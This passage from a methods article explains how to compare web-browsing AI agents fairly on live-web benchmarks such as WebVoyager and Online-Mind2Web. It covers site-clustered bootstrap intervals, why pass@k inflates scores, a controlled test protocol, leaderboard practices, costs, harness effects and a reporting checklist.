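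These gains may be smaller on the live web if websites add noise that affects many tasks in the same run. A paired test on one run per agent can't detect this shared noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value from two single runs describes those runs and doesn't establish that one method is better.

### Tasks on the same site

All the formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but one redesign or bot check can make an agent fail every task on a site. If testers treat 43 failures on Cambridge Dictionary as 43 separate pieces of evidence, their standard error will be too small. Miller found the same problem with groups of questions about one text. On DROP, a reading test, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

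The effect depends on how many tasks share a site. With m tasks on each site and a correlation r between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)r)

WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site and Online-Mind2Web about 2.2. Suppose r, the correlation between results on the same site, is 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration. WebVoyager's standard error would then be 76% larger than the simple formula for independent tasks gives, and Online-Mind2Web's 3% larger. WebVoyager's 643 tasks would carry as much information as about 208 independent ones, and Online-Mind2Web's 300 as much as about 283, so Online-Mind2Web would give the more precise score with fewer than half as many tasks.

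#### How to resample by site

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the results. *Back to Basics* draws individual tasks, which gives almost the same standard errors as the simple formula (2.1 points for its 65.5% on WebVoyager). To allow for shared sites, testers should draw whole sites. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in simulated workspaces, uses this approach for repeated attempts at the same task. Adapted to WebVoyager's 15 sites, it works like this:

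1. For each task, average each agent's results over its runs and subtract one agent's average from the other's.
2. Draw 15 sites at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Take all the tasks from each drawn site, repeating them if the site appears more than once, and calculate the average difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

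Suppose two agents attempt 40 tasks on each of 15 sites. They get identical results on 14 sites, but the last one blocks agent B, and A solves 30 tasks there, so A leads by 5 percentage points overall. McNemar's test on those 30 disagreements, all in A's favour, gives a p-value near zero. Resampling whole sites with replacement is much fairer, because A's entire lead comes from one site. About 36% of the samples omit that site, and the interval for A's lead runs from 0 to 15 points.

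If a site blocks both agents, the failures cancel in the paired difference. Clustering therefore matters most when a site treats the agents differently.

Fifteen sites are few for this method. In simulations for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92% of the time with 15 groups. Intervals based on the t distribution, which are wider when there are few groups, contained it 93 to 95% of the time. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, note that common methods can also fail when groups vary a lot in size. Online-Mind2Web has many more sites, but some have one task and others eight or more. Testers can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library, for paired and clustered comparisons.

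### Why pass@4 is not a success rate

Some papers report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k independent attempts. MolmoWeb-8B scored 78.2% on WebVoyager with one attempt and 94.7% with four. It scored 35.3% and 60.5% on Online-Mind2Web. The model was the same, so the gains of 16.5 and 25.2 points came entirely from the extra attempts.

Gupta and colleagues made five attempts at each task. If c of m attempts succeed, the estimated chance that a random group of k contains a success is

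pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. A task solved once in five attempts adds 0.2 to the single-attempt total but 0.8 to the pass@4 total. An unreliable agent can therefore have a high pass@4.

With one attempt per task, GPT-5 averaged 90.6% in the set-of-marks harness and MolmoWeb averaged 78.2%. MolmoWeb's 94.7% allows multiple attempts per task, so comparing it with GPT-5's 90.6% would make the smaller model look better. A fair comparison would give both agents the same number of attempts.

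A user also can't benefit from four attempts without knowing which one worked. Gupta and colleagues use the benchmark's own judge to pick the successful attempt, so a mistaken pass on any attempt counts as a success. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, an impossible task has about a 19% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. Awadallah and colleagues also report pass@k, but only to estimate how much further training might improve a model, and they say it doesn't represent a real system.

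### Significant differences with the wrong cause

Statistical tests do not remove bias from site drift, unequal step budgets or faulty judges. If a judge scores an agent 10 points too high, running more tasks only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. A drift correction based on a reference agent can also be precise but wrong.

The 18-point gap between the highest and lowest scores for OpenAI's agent on Online-Mind2Web is more than twice the 95% margin, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But both tests used versions of the same agent, so even a gap that large doesn't show that one agent is better than another.

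## What does a controlled comparison look like?

Testers have to prevent unfair differences between agents when they plan a test, because statistics can't remove them afterwards. They can do this by giving every agent the same task set, evaluation window, step budget, judge, location and retry rules. Three existing procedures each cover some of these conditions.

### Emergence WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues store each dated task as a template, and a script fills in the dates on the day of the test. The Bali task asks for a hotel stay from 20 to 24 days after the test, so it never expires, and teams that test a year apart face roughly the same calendar task. The number of clicks can still differ slightly. If the calendar opens on the current month, an agent tested on 30 April has to click forward one month to reach 20 to 24 May, while an agent tested on 1 May can select 21 to 25 May without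 changing the month.

Under the other rules, testers use the specified website, preferably from a US address, and retry only after external failures. Two people grade each attempt. Testers also record a video, the time taken and the final answer so outsiders can check the verdicts.

The procedure sets no limit on steps, time or retries, and Operator's attempts lasted from 29 seconds to about 23 minutes. The procedure also has no rule for scheduling several agents, which wasn't needed because Operator was the only agent tested.

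### The Fara-7B tests

Awadallah and colleagues used a single browser service, Browserbase, with the 100-step cap, five retries and three-run average described earlier. They counted a task as failed if it couldn't finish after the retries. These rules limit steps and retries and reduce the effect of chance, but they don't specify the order or timing of the runs.

The same group's next report, a few months later, shows how a comparison can go wrong. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a new family of models with Fara-7B and reports a gain of 29.3 points on Online-Mind2Web for the 9-billion-parameter version. But the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web scores for Fara-7B and the GPT-5 and o3 agents are identical to those from 2025. Six scores from live websites would be very unlikely to repeat to a tenth of a point, so *Fara-1.5* almost certainly reuses the old results instead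 of running those agents again.

Meanwhile, the team had changed the test by refreshing time-sensitive tasks and adding a second pass, without Browserbase, for tasks that a site had blocked. Both changes probably helped the new models. They can't fully explain a gain of 29.3 points, but it is less certain that the 13.1-point gain on WebVoyager reflects better models. The team could have found out how much the changes contributed by running Fara-7B again on the revised test.

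### The Online-Mind2Web leaderboard

OSU NLP ranks agents in two tables, one by human verdicts and one by WebJudge. Its rules as of July 2026 require each agent to start on the site named in the task, not on Google Search. Developers submit a log of the agent's actions but leave out the text the agent wrote, because it may contain invented claims. The rules also require WebJudge to use o4-mini. OpenAI shut o4-mini down in October, so WebJudge scores from before and after the shutdown may not be comparable.

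Careerflow, a company that supplies human reviewers, now does the human marking. According to Kohli (2026), in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, more than one reviewer marks each attempt, and a quality check and a final review follow. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, a submission needs both a WebJudge score and a human one.

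This controls the starting page and the judging, but developers still run their own agents. OSU NLP's notes on reliable evaluation set no step budget, location, test date or number of attempts. Re-runs are another gap. Careerflow's case study of an agent called Blink describes a task where the requested chart was just below the visible part of the page, and the reviewers noted it for a re-run. That may be fair to the agent, but if developers can repeat attempts that reviewers question, the score starts to resemble pass@2. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would average 96% if it could repeat each failure once. Blink's reported score is perfect, and the case study doesn't give the number of re-runs.

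In Careerflow's copy of the human ranking, Hark's agent Handoff leads with 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 follows with 97.3%, a difference of one task in 300. Although the ranking has one official marker, its rows may not be comparable, because the agents seem to have been tested on different task lists. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use's scores fit the original split of 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks. The scores of Navigator's November 2025 version fit a split of 81, 143 and 76, and Handoff's 95.04% on medium tasks fits 134 of 141.

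### A full protocol

The steps below combine the strongest parts of these procedures with a few that none of them includes.

1. Freeze the task set. Fill in the dates, give each task an identifier, and have a person complete every task by hand in the day or two before the test, from the agents' network. Drop any task the person can't complete and record why. This removes expired tasks. Doing it before anyone sees a result also stops testers from dropping tasks because their agent failed them. Operator solved only 35% of its Booking.com tasks in Akkil and colleagues' test, and without that site its score would rise from 68.6% to about 71%.

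2. Write down the step budget, judge, retry rules and main analysis in advance. Otherwise a team can try several reasonable rules and keep the one that favours its own agent. The budget should state whether it counts turns or actions, and the judge needs an exact model version.

3. Add a reference agent, preferably an open model with saved weights, so that a later team can estimate how far the test has moved.

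4. Run every agent on one task before moving to the next, in random order and with a fresh browser session each time. A sold-out hotel or a new cookie banner is then likely to affect all of them. The random order keeps bot checks from always falling on whichever agent goes last. In *Back to Basics*, the Utah team also left two minutes between attempts on the same Online-Mind2Web site to limit bot checks.

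5. Log how each attempt ended: the agent stopped, ran out of steps, met a block, hit an environment error or crashed. Identify blocks from the screenshots, since an agent may not mention them in its answer. Then report the score with blocks as failures and again without them. This separates an agent's ability from its access to the sites.

6. Hide the agent's identity from the judges. Shuffle the attempts, remove names and show plain screenshots, because the numbered labels of a set-of-marks harness would give the agent away. This prevents markers from favouring their own team's agent. If a language model does the judging, people should also mark a random sample of passes and failures from every agent, to see whether it treats one more leniently than another.

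7. Check every task by hand again after the last run, and drop broken ones for all agents. This catches tasks that expired or changed during the window. Checking only the tasks that one agent failed would raise that agent's score for the same reason that re-checking only failures does.

8. Publish the trajectories, including abandoned attempts, and the result of every attempt at every task. Publication doesn't make the score more accurate, but outsiders can then find mistakes, run paired tests and compare later agents. Princeton's HAL leaderboard encrypts the records that people download, presumably to keep them out of training data.

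A test that alternates agents can be finished in a few days. Suppose three agents each attempt 40 tasks three times on every WebVoyager site. With five minutes per attempt and a two-minute gap between attempts, each site needs 42 hours, and the 15 sites can run in parallel. Testers could do one round a day for three days, so that a single outage can't spoil all three of an agent's attempts at a task.

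The protocol doesn't remove every source of error. Sites may still show different agents different versions of a page, and may block an automated browser from a task that a person can complete. The two hand checks also miss a task that broke and recovered between them. With random order and repeated rounds, these problems should mostly add noise and not favour one agent.

### A new agent against one from last year

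Suppose a team finishes a new agent in December 2026 and wants to compare it with Fara-7B, which scored 34.1% on Online-Mind2Web in late 2025. Fara-7B's weights and harness are still available, so the team can run both agents.

The hand check removes 14 of the 300 tasks. Each agent attempts the other 286 three times, and the second check removes six more. Sites block 5% of Fara-7B's attempts and 1% of the new agent's. Apart from the 2025 score, all the results are invented:

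| | Using Fara-7B's 2025 score | Both run now, blocks count as failures | Both run now, blocked attempts left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New agent | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Fara-7B | 34.1% | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| New agent's lead | 10.9 points | 7.0 points | 5.5 points |

Fara-7B's published score was 34.1%, but it scored 38.0% when the team tested it again. The increase could come from the removed tasks, the new judge that replaced o4-mini, or changes to the websites. The team doesn't need to know which to compare the two agents, because it ran both on the same test. Using the published score would have exaggerated the new agent's lead by almost four points.

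The new agent's 7-point lead is larger than the margin of error for the paired comparison, which would be about 5 points if the agents disagreed on a fifth of the tasks. About 1.5 points of the lead come from sites blocking the new agent less often. If both agents used the same browser and IP address, the new agent may behave in a way that triggers fewer bot checks, which is useful to a customer. If they used different browser services, the service may account for those points.

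Fara-7B also links this comparison to 2025, because it has a score from both years. The separate reference agent is for whoever repeats the comparison in 2027.

### When the old agent is gone

If the old agent ran on a hosted model that its provider has withdrawn, the possible comparisons depend on what the original testers saved.

| Available from the old test | What a later team can do | What remains uncontrolled |
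| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score only | Give wide bounds, or make no comparison | Almost everything |
| Result for each task | Score both agents on the tasks they share | Site drift, judge and step budget |
| Full trajectories as well | Use one judge for both, and cut the longer logs to the smaller budget | Site drift |
| A reference agent's results from both windows | Correct for the average drift | Drift that affects agents differently |

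The shared tasks are fairly easy to find on Online-Mind2Web because the dataset page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists every task that the maintainers changed. They changed 36 on 3 November 2025 and another 10 by 2 January 2026, so an agent tested in the summer of 2025 shares at most 254 of its 300 tasks with the January list. The file list of OSU NLP Group's *Online_Mind2Web_Leaderboard* shows five files of human verdicts published by November 2025, so task-by-task results exist for some older agents.

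Saved trajectories allow a better comparison. The team can mix old and new attempts, hide which is which, and give them all to one judge. The judge has to rely on the saved screenshots rather than today's pages. To check for drift, a person can also compare the screenshots with the current site and mark the tasks whose pages have changed enough to make the old result doubtful.

Those marks can be used to bound the old agent's score on today's sites. Suppose 242 shared tasks still work, and the pages for 20 of them have changed substantially. The old agent solved 133 of the other 222. If it would fail all 20 changed tasks today, its score would be 133/242, or 55.0%. If it would solve them all, its score would be 153/242, or 63.2%. A new agent that solves 170 tasks (70.2%) is ahead by 7 to 15 points. If the new agent solves 145 (59.9%), its score falls inside the range, and the data don't show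 which agent is better. The bounds assume that the old results still hold on the 222 unchanged tasks, and they don't account for chance.

Sometimes it is better not to make a comparison. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a WebVoyager test with 590 tasks, Bing in place of Google, and a majority vote of three GPT-4o verdicts. Each choice is reasonable (Bing was used to avoid blocks), but a team with only the resulting average can't tell how its own agent would have done on those tasks. The team can still cite the score as a past result, along with the test conditions, as long as it doesn't calculate the difference between that score and its own.

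### Does a controlled test cost too much?

Human marking is the expensive part of a controlled comparison. Careerflow charges $3,500 for the 300 Online-Mind2Web trajectories and $10 for each later one, so marking three runs from each of three agents would cost $27,500. Automatic judging is far cheaper. The Utah team paid $92 per run on 280 Online-Mind2Web tasks and $26 per run on 536 WebVoyager tasks.

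The cost of running an agent varies widely. HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page lists $171 for a run of GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness and $1,577 for its most accurate run of Claude Sonnet 4. According to HAL, some of these figures are double the true cost.

A team with little money should cut repeated runs before it stops rerunning the old agent. Running each agent once in the same week gives a noisy comparison, but testers can estimate that noise, whereas running the new agent three times and comparing it with a copied score for the old one gives a precise number with an unknown bias. The team can also have a language model judge every run while paying people to grade a random sample. It can use a smaller task set too, if it draws the tasks at random in advance and accepts a wider margin of error.

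### Do matched conditions handicap some agents?

Forcing every agent into one harness can put some of them at a disadvantage. In *Back to Basics*, Fara1.5-4B, the smallest of the new Fara models, solved 48.4% of 62 self-hosted tasks in its own harness and 34.7% in the one that the Utah team used for its other models. The first figure is from a single run, but the gap of more than 13 points is large.

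A poor adapter, the code that links a harness to a benchmark, can lower scores even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete adapter replaced a basic one. A low score in somebody else's software may therefore be due to a poorly connected agent.

Most of the conditions that need matching are outside the agent. Testers can use the same tasks, dates, judge, location and retry rules while letting each agent keep its own screen format and action list. Awadallah and colleagues did this with UI-TARS in 2025, running it in a harness that already had the model's own action loop.

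Some adjustments are unavoidable. The Fara-1.5 models stop to ask the user's permission before an irreversible action, and an automated test has no user. Awadallah and colleagues had the harness send a fixed reply telling the model to continue without taking the irreversible action. They also removed the action for asking the user a question from agents that hadn't learned to use it. This treats the agents differently but puts each in a situation it can handle. Testers should publish such adjustments, because a more helpful reply could easily give the agent a hint.

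### What if users only care about the best configuration?

If the test compares agents at their best configurations, each developer needs the same chance to find one. Testers can give every developer the same practice tasks and tuning budget, then freeze the settings before anyone sees the scored tasks.

Tuning on the scored tasks favours whoever tries more settings. Suppose a team tries ten equally good configurations on 300 tasks, and any two of them have different outcomes on 20% of the tasks. On average, luck alone would make the highest of the ten scores about three percentage points too high. If the rival agent ran once with default settings, that difference would look like a real advantage.

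The best configuration may also cost much more, though not always. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a terminal benchmark on which one model scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. A comparison for users should report cost and waiting time alongside the success rate.

### Comparing models or comparing systems

The right design depends on the decision that the result will support.

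| Decision | Keep the same | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model to build on | Harness, repeated with at least one other harness | Model |
| Whether to adopt a new harness | Model, repeated with at least one other model | Harness |
| Which product to use | Tasks, window, judge, retry rules, and a limit on time or money | The whole product |

Repeating the test with a second harness matters because models respond differently to the same software. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that a harness could help one model and hurt another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) crosses up to four models with four harnesses on six benchmarks, so readers can see whether one model leads in every harness or only in some. It repeats every task four times. The study also tests two developers' own pairings, such as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, but treats these as complete systems, separate from the crossed results.

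*CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 198 tasks that span several websites, makes both kinds of comparison. It tests five commercial browser agents through their official interfaces with default settings, as a customer would use them, which helps someone choose a product. It also runs three models in the Browser Use harness with a limit of 50 steps, which helps a developer choose a model. If a product beats a Browser Use agent, readers can't tell whether the model, the harness or a different step limit made the difference.

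Mixing up the two designs can produce a false claim about a model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A rival model that scored 50% in the standard harness would be about 4 points ahead of Claude in that harness and about 5 points behind Claude Code. The 4-point lead is a comparison of the models. The Claude Code score shows what a customer of that product would get, but the 5-point gap is little evidence about the rival until the rival is also tested in its own developer's harness.

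### Reporting checklist

*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require the model, harness version, dataset version and a hash of the test environment (a short code that changes if any file does). Nobody can take a hash of the live web, so dates, locations and saved screenshots have to do that job. A live-web report should give:

- the exact model and harness versions, including any settings changed for the test
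- the task file, with identifiers, filled-in dates, and a reason for every edit or removal
- the first and last day of testing, and the order in which the agents ran
- the browser service, location, login state and pacing of requests
- every limit on steps, time or money, what counts as a step, and the share of attempts that reached each limit
- the retry rules, the number of retries per agent, and any human help
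- the judge's version and instructions, whether it knew which agent acted, and its errors on a sample marked by people
- the number of blocks, environment errors and agent crashes, and how each affected the score
- the number of runs, the result of every attempt, and a paired margin for each claimed lead
- the reference agent's score
- the trajectories, or the reason for withholding them
- the source and date of any score copied from another test
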